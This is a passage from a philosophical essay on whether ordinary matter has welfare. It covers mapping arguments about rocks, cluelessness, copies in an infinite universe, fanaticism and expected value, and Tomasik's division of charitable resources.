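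A rock is different because the mapping supplies the creature's behaviour as well as its signals. An interpreter who can map the rock to a creature that suffers in a fire and tries to escape can also map it to one that enjoys the heat and stays. The two mappings may be about equally long, but even a small difference in length matters. With weights of 2⁻ᴷ, a pain whose mapping is one bit shorter than the matching pleasure's has twice the weight, so a third of their combined weight remains after the pleasure is subtracted. If one 20-bit instruction turns each painful program into a different pleasant one, and another does the reverse, this guarantees only that neither side outweighs the other by more than about a million to one.

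Pains and pleasures in matter would have to cancel out almost exactly. If each is ten billion times as large as humanity's total, an imbalance of one part in ten billion is as large as that total. Counting every interpretation equally, instead of weighting them, could make the pairing exact. But then every pain of a person on fire would also be paired with a pleasure under another interpretation, and the argument would imply that burning people is harmless.

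In the simplest systems, it may be unclear whether an experience is good or bad. Tomasik imagines a cartoon character who gets beaten up, and asks whether the character suffers or has a body that makes injury fun. Nothing in the moving pixels settles this. He expects physical processes that resemble avoidance to be roughly as common as those that resemble seeking, at least before further investigation.

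Even if matter contained equal amounts of happiness and suffering, the total would be a large negative number if suffering counts for more. With 10 units of each, and each unit of suffering counting twice, the total is 10 − 20 = −10. Some people would deny that there is any happiness to offset the suffering. Tomasik notes that some Buddhists would regard both seeking and avoiding as striving, and so as suffering. He also notes that Schopenhauer saw even gravity and electricity as expressions of an endless, painful will.

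Even if the total is balanced, we may still have reason to reduce the pain. Doctors in a hospital with equal amounts of pain and pleasure would still have a reason to treat the pain. The mirror argument supports inaction only where removing a pain always removes an equal pleasure. This may be true of contrived interpretations, but nobody has shown that it is true of simple physical processes.

### Not knowing what helps a particle

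Gottlieb and Fischer accept that people affect electrons all the time, since everything we do changes the paths of countless particles. But they doubt that we can affect electrons' welfare in a way that could guide our choices. Their test case is pair annihilation, in which an electron meets a positron, its antimatter counterpart, and the two turn into two photons. The process may be too quick for the electron to feel, but we could think of it as the electron's death. On a deprivationist view, death is bad for someone if it deprives them of a good future, and good if it spares them a bad one.

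Gottlieb and Fischer see three problems with concluding that annihilation harms or benefits electrons. Epicureans hold that death is neither good nor bad for the one who dies. Electrons may also turn out not to be fundamental, and whatever is fundamental may be harder to affect. The most serious problem is that we have no idea whether an electron's future would have been good or bad. If panpsychism is true, the photons produced may also have experiences, in which case annihilation replaces two subjects with two others.

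If pain is bad, it is bad for electrons as well as for eagles, but in practice we don't know what causes an electron pain. We know very little about what it is like to be a bat, yet we know that cutting off its wings without an anaesthetic would hurt it. Electrons have no evolutionary history or physiology from which we could infer what hurts them. Gottlieb and Fischer conclude that electrons may be like "sentient aliens outside our light cone", too far away for anything we do to reach them. We can care about such beings, but they don't affect what we should do.

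The comparison is slightly misleading because our actions affect electrons but not those aliens. We lack only the knowledge of whether our effect on electrons is good, and that could change. Someone might therefore argue that we are obliged to spend huge resources studying electrons' welfare because there are so many of them. Gottlieb and Fischer reply that nobody knows how to begin such research and that its chance of success is vanishingly small, so only a controversial decision theory that always maximises expected value could require it.

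Tomasik himself proposed the ignorance argument in 2006. He applied it even to creating new matter, because we could not tell whether a new asteroid would contain more happiness or more suffering. Arepo, a commenter on the utilitarian forum Felicifia, later generalized it: "assume equal expected value to your ignorances". Tomasik now thinks this is too quick. He argues on Reducing Suffering that a little more thought might show that happiness and suffering in physics are not perfectly balanced, and that people may stop at the ignorance argument because they don't want to spend their lives helping atoms.

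Suppose that some change to matter would either add or remove ten billion times humanity's total welfare. At even odds, its expected value is zero. If further thought raised the chance of a good result from 50% to 50.01%, the expected value would be two million times humanity's total welfare. But still more thought could move the odds the other way, and we don't know which way they will move until we have done the thinking. This is a reason to investigate before deciding whether to change matter.

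For people who give extra weight to suffering, equal chances of happiness and suffering have a negative expected value. If an electron's future is equally likely to contain one unit of happiness or one unit of suffering, and suffering counts double, its expected value is ½ − 1 = −½. Annihilating the electron would then be good in expectation, at least if the photons produced feel nothing.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

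Whether ignorance makes an expected effect zero depends on the kind of ignorance. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves discusses someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive, and those children change the world in turn. The good and bad effects won't actually cancel out. If each of a million independent effects randomly adds or subtracts one unit, the sum is typically about 800 units from zero, and this distance tends to grow with the number of effects.

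The unforeseeable effects can still cancel out in expectation. For every story in which helping the lady leads to a dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks we should give the two stories equal probability. The decision can then rest on the effects we can foresee.

Complex cluelessness arises when we have different kinds of reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Because these arguments are not symmetric, we have no basis for treating them as equally strong.

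Moving a stone across a garden is a case of simple cluelessness about its particles. The move might put them in a more comfortable arrangement, but leaving the stone where it is might do so just as easily. Pair annihilation is less clear, because it has the same effect every time and the open question is whether that effect is good. Dividing the probability evenly doesn't settle this, because the answer depends on how we list the possibilities. If an electron is equally likely to be happy, neutral or suffering, its expected welfare is zero. If we start with even odds on whether it suffers, and split the other half equally between happy and neutral, its expected welfare is ¼ − ½ = −¼. Greaves knows that the principle of treating unknown possibilities alike has this defect, and she defends it only for cases like that of the old lady, where each story has an exact counterpart.

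Tomasik's speculations about temperature, repulsion and net forces move the problem closer to complex cluelessness. They are weak but asymmetrical reasons, and they apply to large, predictable changes such as heating or cooling a planet.

Greaves explores the idea that people in such a position should have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose a change to matter would either raise or lower total welfare by V, and our probability that it would raise welfare ranges from 40% to 60%. The expected value of the change then ranges from −0.2V to +0.2V. A liberal rule permits an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value at every probability in the range, so it permits both making the change and refraining. A stricter rule forbids an option if some alternative has a higher expected value at even one probability in the range, so it forbids both.

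This result is a problem for anyone who hoped that ignorance would let us go back to caring only about people and animals. If V is large enough, the range includes both positive and negative values even when the change would also save a million lives. Complex cluelessness about matter would then prevent human welfare from settling the choice. This danger is remote as long as people can affect only the matter near them and each atom has no more than the break-even amount. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. If that is right, the ignorance argument would be less secure even for the stone in the garden.

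### Turning a rock into a computer

An example is the easiest way to test the claim that nothing we do changes the total. An engineer makes a computer from a kilogram of rock, which has about 3 × 10²⁵ atoms. The computer runs a painful program that would be worth −100 at full weight. Its ordinary interpretation has a weight of 0.7, and its other interpretations are worth nothing. Let *a* be the welfare of a single atom.

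| View | Rock | Computer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every interpretation counts equally | Every possible pain and pleasure | Every possible pain and pleasure | None, or undefined |
| Interpretations have weights, and atoms feel nothing | Almost 0 | −70 | About −70 |
| Interpretations have weights, and each atom has welfare *a* | 3 × 10²⁵ × *a* | 3 × 10²⁵ × *a* − 70 | −70, plus any change in *a* |
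| Welfare depends only on the amount of energy | Fixed by the energy | The same | None |

On unlimited pancomputationalism without weights, a rock and a computer both already run every program, including painful ones, so building a computer to run a painful program seems to change nothing. But a person's body also implements every computation, whether or not someone is torturing that person, so anyone who uses this argument to ignore rocks has to ignore torture too.

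When implementations are weighted, the engineer lowers total welfare by about 70 units. The rock already contained contrived versions of the painful program, but their weights were so small that losing them or gaining others hardly changes the total. A pleasant program would have raised the total instead, so the choice of program matters, roughly as common sense suggests.

In the third row, the atoms' combined welfare might be far larger than 70 units, but the atoms are present both before and after the work, so their welfare cancels out unless the work changes it. If running the computer warmed the atoms and changed *a* by 1%, this would outweigh the program only if *a* were larger than about 2 × 10⁻²². If a person's welfare is about 100 units, an atom at the break-even figure has 10⁻⁶⁸, about 46 orders of magnitude below that threshold.

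Tomasik points out that the value of a rock's present state also affects how we should judge space colonisation. If most of the universe feels nothing, turning it into computers can only add suffering. If it already suffers, intelligent beings might find ways to reduce that suffering, though they might also increase it.

Tomasik speculates that sentience might depend directly on energy, which is the view in the last row. A 70-kilogram person has a total energy of about 6 × 10¹⁸ joules, nearly all of it in their mass, and this barely changes whether they are in agony or enjoying a concert. Energy could therefore determine at most how much experience there is. How pleasant it is must depend on something else, such as how the matter is arranged, and people can change that. Tomasik also wonders whether energy might be more painful than matter, in which case we should want to slow down nuclear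 fission.

### Copies that do not respond

Dust theory holds that scattered states make up every possible mind, so it too seems to make total welfare unchangeable. Readers have asked Egan why his characters should care about their goals if the same events must happen to some version of them anyway. He answers that human nature would make some people passive and others not, and that he chose to write the more interesting story. This explains why the characters keep acting but doesn't address whether they have any reason to.

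Tomasik gives a better answer, using a bet. Three identical copies of a person run on computers, one in a blue room and two in red rooms, and none can see its room's colour. If they all bet on red, two of the three win. Under some contrived interpretation, the walls of a building contain further copies that win regardless of which colour the person bets on. Someone who cared equally about all these copies would have no reason to prefer either bet.

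But only the copies on the computers reliably carry out whatever the person chooses. An interpretation of the wall that has matched the person's thoughts so far will almost certainly fail at the next step, unless someone rewrites it afterwards to fit. Tomasik, who gives contrived interpretations very little weight anyway, takes this as a practical reason to focus on the computers. The point also holds for someone who gives contrived minds full weight. If a mind's whole life comes from the mapping, nothing we do to the wall can help it, so we can leave it out when comparing our options.

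The invariance argument therefore gives us a good reason to ignore the contrived minds in rocks when we make decisions, but no reason to ignore people, computers or simple processes whose character depends on how matter is arranged.

In another version of the argument, random fluctuations eventually produce every kind of object, including a superintelligence that does whatever we might have done to physics. Tomasik replies that our actions could still make a difference for an astronomical number of years before then. And if there are two ways to change physics permanently, whoever acts first can choose between them, while a superintelligence that formed by chance would in effect choose at random.

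### If every experience already exists

The broadest argument for inaction assumes that the universe is infinite. Bostrom writes in *Quantity of Experience* that astronomical evidence suggests this may well be true, and that random processes in any region have some chance of producing a brain in any given state. With infinitely many regions, every possible human brain state would occur somewhere with probability one, whatever we do. If an exact copy of an experience adds nothing to the original, we cannot create any pain or pleasure that would not have existed anyway.

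Bostrom uses "Unification" for the claim that two brains in exactly the same state share one experience, so a copy adds nothing. "Duplication" is the opposite claim, that there are two experiences, even though neither brain could tell them apart. Copying a brain in severe pain would double the pain if Duplication is true, but if Unification is true, it would add no pain, and so pain would be no objection to making the copy.

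Unification also makes experience depend on events that seem irrelevant. Your brain might start to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first enters a state that exists nowhere else, and stop at 10:34 because a brain in a distant galaxy once went through the states that follow. Bostrom found only one explicit opinion on Unification in print, that of Arnold Zuboff, who supported it. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Someone swaps matching pieces until all the matter has changed ends. If you were one of the brains, you would finish on the other side without having crossed the table at any particular moment. Zuboff infers that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, however we describe who has moved.

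Bostrom treats the ethical result as a reason to reject Unification. If Unification were true in an infinite universe, nobody could cause any pain, and any ethics concerned with experience would lose its content. It is much more plausible that we can cause pain, and so that copies count. A theory of mind can be true even if its moral consequences are unwelcome, so this argument may seem like wishful thinking. But the physical facts are the same on both views, and Bostrom suggests that the claim that there are two experiences gets part of its meaning from its consequences for ethics and evidence. If so, a judgement about whether a second torture would be bad is relevant to how we should count experiences.

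His argument about evidence doesn't rely on moral judgement. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, a small fraction of observers measure 3.1 by mistake. We trust the 2.7 reading because most observers see the correct value. If identical experiences count only once, each possible experience of either reading exists once, and the correct reading is no more common than the wrong one. We could then learn very little about the universe from measurements, including whether it is infinite, so Unification undermines the evidence that the argument for inaction needs. A defender could follow Müller and base expectations on a measure instead of the number of copies. That might preserve the evidence, but it would not explain what is wrong with making a copy of someone in agony.

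Unification also conflicts with the claim that matter's welfare is vast. Undisturbed hydrogen atoms in their lowest energy state are all alike, so if identical experiences count once, these atoms share a single faint experience, however many there are. Anyone who multiplies an atom's welfare by 10⁸⁰ assumes Duplication and can't then appeal to Unification to show that nothing we do matters.

### When the difference has no value

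Duplication still leaves a problem in an infinite universe. If infinitely many people are already in pain, hurting one more leaves the total infinite, and subtracting one infinite total from another gives no definite answer. The usual remedy is to compare the two outcomes place by place. They differ only in whether that one person is in pain, so the difference is one pain.

This works as long as the differences add up to a definite number. If an action helps and harms infinitely many beings by one unit each, the result depends on how we add them: (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … gives 0, while 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + … gives 1. Even helping someone across the road may have endless consequences if the future is infinite. In cases of simple cluelessness, we can avoid the problem by working out the expected difference at each place before adding. The unforeseeable differences then have an expected value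 of zero, and only the foreseeable ones remain.

If all interpretations count equally, no such method is available for the rock that becomes a computer. The two objects have different physical states, so there is no privileged way to match each interpretation of the rock with one of the computer. Under some matchings, the computer is better than the rock, under others it is worse, and under others nothing changes, so the first row of the table has "None, or undefined". Someone who wants the answer to be "none" has to choose a matching that makes it so, and an opponent could just as freely choose one on which building the computer is a catastrophe.

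## Fanaticism and expected value

Suppose someone is almost sure that matter feels nothing, but allows a one in a billion chance that it has welfare totalling 10²⁰ times that of all animals, humans included. An option's expected value is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. The expected welfare of matter is therefore 10⁻⁹ × 10²⁰ = 10¹¹ times that of all animals, and anyone who maximises expected value should put matter first, provided they can find some way to improve its welfare. Greater scepticism would change this only if the probability fell below 10⁻²⁰, and few people can claim to be that sure of anything about consciousness.

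Basing a decision on such a small probability is fanaticism. *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney, 2026) describes a fanatic as someone who would give up any finite amount for a slim chance of a big enough gain, or to avoid a slim chance of a big enough loss.

Suppose instead that matter certainly has welfare, and that its total is 10¹¹ times that of all animals. The expected value is the same as before, but this case involves no gamble. Here it seems wrong that an enormous number of barely noticeable experiences should outweigh all the agony and joy of animals. This problem, swamping by numbers, would remain even if we knew everything about consciousness.

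Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, separates the same two problems for very small animals. His title adapts Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", which can be reached by starting with a million people who have a million units of pleasure each, then repeatedly doubling the population while taking one unit from everyone. The total nearly doubles at almost every step, but the series ends with a vast population whose lives contain one unit each. In Sebo's version, which is the swamping problem, if ants would have more pleasure in total than humans and we had to choose which to bring into existence, we should choose the ants. The other problem, which he calls "Pascal's bugging", arises when microbes are very unlikely to be sentient but so numerous that we should still put them first.

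Ignoring tiny probabilities can help only with fanaticism. Denying that faint experiences can outweigh strong ones helps with swamping. It also helps with the wager, unless the unlikely hypothesis is that each atom feels as much as a person. Weights that shrink fast enough would prevent the large total, but they do little to discount the simplest computations.

### The price of rejecting fanaticism

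In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are about to die and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999². Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

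Each exchange seems sensible, but making all of them seems mad. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness.** For any sure gain, and any probability above zero, there is some larger gain that would be better to have at that probability. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- **Timidity.** In some cases, no increase in a gain, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in its probability.
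- **Non-transitivity.** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If the devil can always make the next exchange an improvement, and betterness is transitive, then the last ticket is better than the first, which is the reckless conclusion. The same reasoning applies to years of suffering, where Beckstead and Thomas find timidity even less plausible because extra years don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

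They also argue that timidity is harder to defend than refusing one of the devil's offers might suggest. A timid theory might imply that a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however large, is no better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000. Suppose we change the 10% gamble so that 99% of wins save 10,000 lives and the other 1% save only 999. This is surely an improvement, and so is a further change to 100,000 and 998. After a thousand such improvements, the gamble offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. Each change made the gamble better, yet the timid theory implies that the final gamble is no better than the original.

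*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) reaches a similar result without assuming that we should maximise expected value. Suppose someone holds that a one in a billion chance of relieving suffering in matter, however much there is, is never better than certainly saving a life. This view has one of two odd consequences. If the gamble can be better than certainly curing one headache, the ranking depends on scale. When a life counts as a million headaches, multiplying both benefits by a million makes the sure benefit worth a life, and the gamble is no longer better, although its odds are the same and its benefit has grown in proportion. If the gamble can't be better than curing the headache, or than any smaller sure benefit, then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that an astronomical benefit at the lower one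 is no better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

Wilkinson's other arguments concern events that nobody can now affect. On some theories that avoid fanaticism, adding the same amount of value to every possible outcome can change which option is better. Whether to take a gamble today could then depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Likewise, whether to fund a risky medical trial could depend on whether hydrogen suffers in distant galaxies. A theory can avoid this by ignoring these background facts, but it then faces what Wilkinson calls the Indology Objection. Such a theory would require you to prefer the gamble while you are uncertain about ancient India, even though you already know that you would not prefer it once you learned what happened there.

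Philosophers still dispute these arguments. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) examines the Indology argument and Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant places and times. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson replies to later objections from Russell and Goodsell and argues that an Egyptology argument's premises can be defended.

Fanaticism also seems absurd, but Wilkinson doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities are very reliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in 1,000,000. This is a good reason to discount the feeling that fanaticism is absurd, but it is an equally good reason to discount a feeling that some tiny risk is worth taking seriously.

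People often defend maximising expected value on the grounds that it gives the best results in the long run. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that we live only once and make too few decisions to count on rare gains. Wilkinson answers that how the world goes is what matters in ethics, and countless people make decisions that affect it. If they all accept good gambles, even the improbable ones will eventually succeed. This works for independent gambles, but bets on whether atoms feel anything all depend on the same fact. If atoms feel nothing, every such bet loses, no matter how many people make one.

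### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest way to stop the wager is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold, such as one in a million. But the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose someone gives a total probability of one in 100,000 to the hypothesis that matter has welfare, spread evenly over a hundred versions of it. Each version has a probability of one in ten million, so the person would ignore every version if they considered each separately, but not the hypothesis as a whole.

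Beckstead and Thomas formulate a better rule, tail discounting, which ignores the best and worst extremes of a prospect except to break ties. An outcome belongs to the bad extreme if the chance of getting something at least that bad is below the threshold, so dividing the hypothesis into versions makes no difference. But if the threshold is one in a million, and new evidence raises the probability that matter suffers from 0.99 in a million to 1.01 in a million, a person could go from ignoring matter completely to devoting all their resources to it. The rule also doesn't help anyone who finds panpsychism fairly plausible, since a probability of one in five is above any reasonable threshold.

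Jonathan Birch's book *The Edge of Sentience* proposes a more practical threshold. According to *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong 2025), Birch recommends considering precautions for "sentience candidates", which are beings that have a realistic possibility of being sentient and for which there is enough evidence to identify what might harm them. Birch includes all adult insects but does not consider plants even a priority for investigation. Atoms would presumably fail both tests. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that it is unclear why he treats theories that locate consciousness in the midbrain as credible but dismisses theories that extend it to all living things as speculation. The requirement to know what might harm a being is easier to justify, because nobody can design a precaution without knowing what to prevent.

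### Limiting how much value there can be

Another way to stop the wager is to put a limit on how good or bad things can get. Let one unit be the suffering of all animals, and let the badness of x units be

1,000 × (1 − e^(−x/1,000)).

The first unit of suffering has a badness of almost exactly 1, but each later unit adds less than the one before, and the total never reaches 1,000. A one-in-a-billion chance of any amount of suffering in matter then has an expected badness of at most 10⁻⁶. Someone who thinks matter almost certainly feels nothing should therefore help animals. The wager would fail for any limit well below a billion.

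The limit gives a much stranger result if matter certainly contains 10¹¹ units of suffering. The total badness is then so close to 1,000 that ending all animal suffering, or half the suffering in matter, would make practically no difference. Beckstead and Thomas make the same objection about good lives, arguing that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty can't be trivial just because wonderful things once happened in remote galaxies.

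A limit can also make decisions depend on an unlikely possibility. Suppose someone is almost certain that matter is full of suffering, but leaves a one-in-a-billion chance that it feels nothing. Helping animals makes a noticeable difference only in the unlikely case, so how they treat animals would depend on that case. Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar problem in a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was as good as it seems, the world is already near the limit, and benefiting everyone alive adds almost nothing. A policy that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, could then be better than one that benefits everyone alive.

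Limiting value also has a drawback in everyday cases. *Evaluating the Infinite* notes that anyone who accepts a limit can no longer say that an extra happy life always adds the same value, however many others exist. Limiting value therefore helps people who doubt that matter has welfare, but works badly for those who are confident that it does.

### Whether faint experiences add up

Sebo identifies three parts of utilitarianism that one could give up to avoid swamping. Someone who rejects hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, might say that the welfare of ants and humans can't be compared. Someone who rejects totalism can deny that the largest sum is best. And someone who rejects maximisation can agree that a world is best without feeling obliged to bring it about.

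Some alternatives to totalism still let the combined welfare of atoms outweigh that of people. Ranking outcomes by average welfare gives the same order as ranking them by total welfare when the population is fixed, because every total is divided by the same number. Prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off, could make the problem worse, since an atom with almost no welfare is worse off than a happy person.

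A more promising alternative is a threshold of intensity, below which no number of pains can be as bad as one severe pain. But a series like the devil's seems to cross any such threshold. The series starts with one person's agony. Each step makes the pain a tenth of a per cent milder but gives it to ten times as many subjects, which seems worse overall. After about 161,000 steps, the pain is 10⁻⁷⁰ times as intense as at the start, as faint as an atom's experience at Tomasik's break-even point. Someone who denies that the last situation is worse than the first has to reject one of the steps or give up transitivity.

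A threshold may be easier to draw for pain than for probability. Beckstead and Thomas point out that probability has a well-understood structure with no natural line between high and low, while the structure of well-being is more mysterious. There might be a real difference between a pain that its subject can hardly bear and one they barely notice. But a threshold of intensity would not cover every kind of faint experience. On Bostrom's view, a system can have a tiny amount of an agony as intense as anyone else's. Excluding that agony would require a threshold for the degree of implementation, and he argued that the amount of experience falls smoothly as implementation weakens.

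Sebo accepts the rebugnant conclusion in principle. He thinks self-interest, prejudice for our own species and insensitivity to large numbers would make it seem wrong to us even if it were right. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong take no side on whether to accept such conclusions or reject the principles behind them, but they object that Sebo softens what his principles imply. They imagine a runaway trolley that will kill either a human stranger or two ants. Sebo treats equal weight for all moral patients and equal consideration across species as serious possibilities, and they argue that these two views together would favour saving the ants.

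They also imagine a citizens' panel that represents each species in proportion to its numbers, its degree of sentience and the probability that it is sentient. If each insect has a 10% chance of having a millionth of a person's sentience, insects would get about a hundred seats for every human seat. By the same rule, if there is a one-in-a-billion chance that each atom in the observable universe has 10⁻⁶⁰ of a person's sentience, atoms would get ten seats for every human seat.

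Someone could treat such results as proof that the principles are wrong. This is more reasonable than using a moral judgement to refute panpsychism, because a rule for adding up welfare is itself a moral claim, and our evidence for it includes judgements about cases. But the judgement has to be about atoms that do feel something. If every atom really were in slight discomfort, would it be right to leave every person and animal in agony to relieve it? Anyone who answers no has some evidence against adding up welfare without limit, but not much guidance about what should replace it.

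### Humans or particles as the unit

On his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives two objections to the wager. One is that its result depends on the unit we use to measure value. He compares this to the two-envelopes paradox, in which you hold one of two envelopes, and one contains twice as much money as the other. If yours contains x, the other seems equally likely to contain 2x or x/2, which averages 1.25x, so you should apparently swap. But once you had swapped, the same reasoning would favor swapping back.

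Suppose you give equal credence to two moral views, one on which an atom matters 10⁻⁶⁰ times as much as a person and one on which it matters 10⁻⁸⁰ times as much.

| | Atom worth 10⁻⁶⁰ of a person | Atom worth 10⁻⁸⁰ of a person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One person as the unit** | | | |
| All atoms | 10²⁰ | 1 | about 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| All people | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| **One atom as the unit** | | | |
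| All atoms | 10⁸⁰ | 10⁸⁰ | 10⁸⁰ |
| All people | 10⁷⁰ | 10⁹⁰ | about 5 × 10⁸⁹ |

Atoms outweigh people by a factor of about five billion if the unit is a person, but people outweigh atoms by the same factor if the unit is an atom. The results differ because the first calculation assumes that a person matters equally on both views, and the second assumes that an atom does. Tomasik gives a more extreme example, in which fundamental physics is the baseline and people matter infinitely more on the view that it has no value. This example is less convincing, because an atom can't serve as a unit on a view that gives atoms no value.

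The objection is strongest for someone who, like Tomasik, thinks that panpsychism is a moral attitude, because different moral attitudes have no common scale for comparing value. Someone who instead believes there is a fact about whether atoms feel has a good reason to use the human unit, because they know what a headache is like, and it hurts just as much whether or not hydrogen feels anything. For them, only the atom's value is uncertain, so the original wager still holds.

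Even for moral uncertainty, the choice of unit doesn't remove fanaticism in general. Beckstead and Thomas consider a person who is unsure which theory of value is right and treats this uncertainty like any other. If they respect any preference that all the theories share, their overall utility has to be a weighted sum of the utilities that the theories assign:

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ.

Because every α is greater than zero, the sum has no limit if even one theory puts no limit on value, and the person must then be reckless. Changing the unit changes the α's but leaves them above zero, so even if it reverses the result for 10⁸⁰ atoms, some larger number of atoms would restore it. People can avoid this conclusion by handling moral uncertainty differently, for instance by following only the theory they find most probable.

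### Countless rival wagers

Tomasik also objects that we could invent any number of similar wagers, each implying that something different matters most. The wager on matter has an expected value of 10¹¹ times the welfare of all animals. An invented wager with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and a payoff of 10¹⁰⁰ on the same scale has an expected value of 10⁷⁰, so a consistent fanatic would choose it over the wager on matter.

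A reckless person would value any chance of an infinite payoff above relieving a finite amount of suffering in matter. Tomasik describes a proposal by Mark Hogarth in which a computer in an unusual spacetime runs for an infinite time, while an observer who receives its signals waits only a finite time. If such a computer could run happy minds, it could provide an infinite payoff. Hogarth admits that his examples are physically dubious, but nobody has completely ruled them out. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could build a utopia but spend nearly everything on a search for infinite value. The search keeps failing, but they continue because they are never certain it is hopeless.

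Rival wagers show that a person who puts matter first because of a tiny probability has no stable reason to stop there, though they don't show that matter is unimportant. Tomasik says he takes the argument seriously because panpsychism now seems to him to follow plausibly from his other views, rather than being one random possibility among many. This is a fair answer, but it relies on a much higher probability. It leaves him mostly with the problem of swamping, while the rival wagers remain an objection for people who think panpsychism is extremely improbable.

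### Tomasik's division of resources

Tomasik's practical solution is to split resources between higher animals (10%), insects (25%), future digital minds (40%) and speculative possibilities such as physics (25%). He bases the split on a model by Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord, in which a person's moral views are like parties in a parliament. When a policy would help one party and harm another, he imagines them bargaining, each giving up points it cares less about. He says this avoids the conclusion that all our effort should go to "the suffering neutrinos and gluons". It also lets him think about physics without worrying that he will neglect animals.

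The general approach is principled because it needs no exchange rate between moral views, which avoids the two-envelopes problem, and because no view can dominate just by implying that more is at stake. If astronomers found a thousand times as many atoms, the share for physics would stay at 25%. Someone who thinks scale should matter would call this a defect, but any rule that prevents domination has to ignore increases in scale beyond some point.

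The percentages are harder to defend. Tomasik calls them plausible but does not derive them. If shares should follow how probable a person finds each view, 25% is far too much for someone who sees a one in a billion chance that concern for matter is warranted. Out of a million dollars, that person would set aside a tenth of a cent. The shares also depend on how we count parties, because concern for particles, fields and empty space could be one party or three. The same wager also arises within the quarter set aside for speculation, where Tomasik thinks attempts to change the long-run future of physics may matter more than anything else. The split still limits how much a person can lose by following such arguments.

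### What people would do differently

A donor with a million dollars could spend it on helping people and animals, or on research into whether matter suffers and how to help it. The table assumes such research has some chance of success.

| Donor's approach | One in a billion chance that matter has welfare | Near certainty that it has a vast total of faint welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | Fund the research, unless a rival wager offers more | Fund the research |
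| Ignore tiny probabilities | Help people and animals | Fund the research |
| Limit total value | Help people and animals | Find that most options make almost no difference |
| Give severe pain priority over any number of faint ones | Help people and animals, unless atoms might suffer severely | Help people and animals |
| Divide resources by credence | Spend a tenth of a cent on the research | Spend most of the money on the research |
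| Use Tomasik's split | Spend up to $250,000 on the research | Spend up to $250,000 on the research |

For now, the differences are smaller than the table suggests, because nobody knows what would benefit any minds in ordinary matter. Sebo warns that we could leave tiny beings out of our decisions if we had no knowledge or power to help them at all, but that if we have even a little, our limitations are just one factor in the calculation, and a large enough population could still outweigh them.

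Several of these approaches could agree on protecting humanity's future, because later generations may know more. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that this protection would be good in ordinary ways and would also give our descendants the best chance of achieving anything larger. The reasons would still be strange, since a fanatic might want to prevent climate change mainly because doing so slightly raises the chance of an infinite payoff.

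The agreement also depends on expecting those descendants to do more good than harm. Tomasik worries that they might fill space with more active physics, and so with more suffering. Where people disagree about this, he generally recommends improving cooperation and wisdom rather than pursuing policies that are good only under particular assumptions about sentience and physics.
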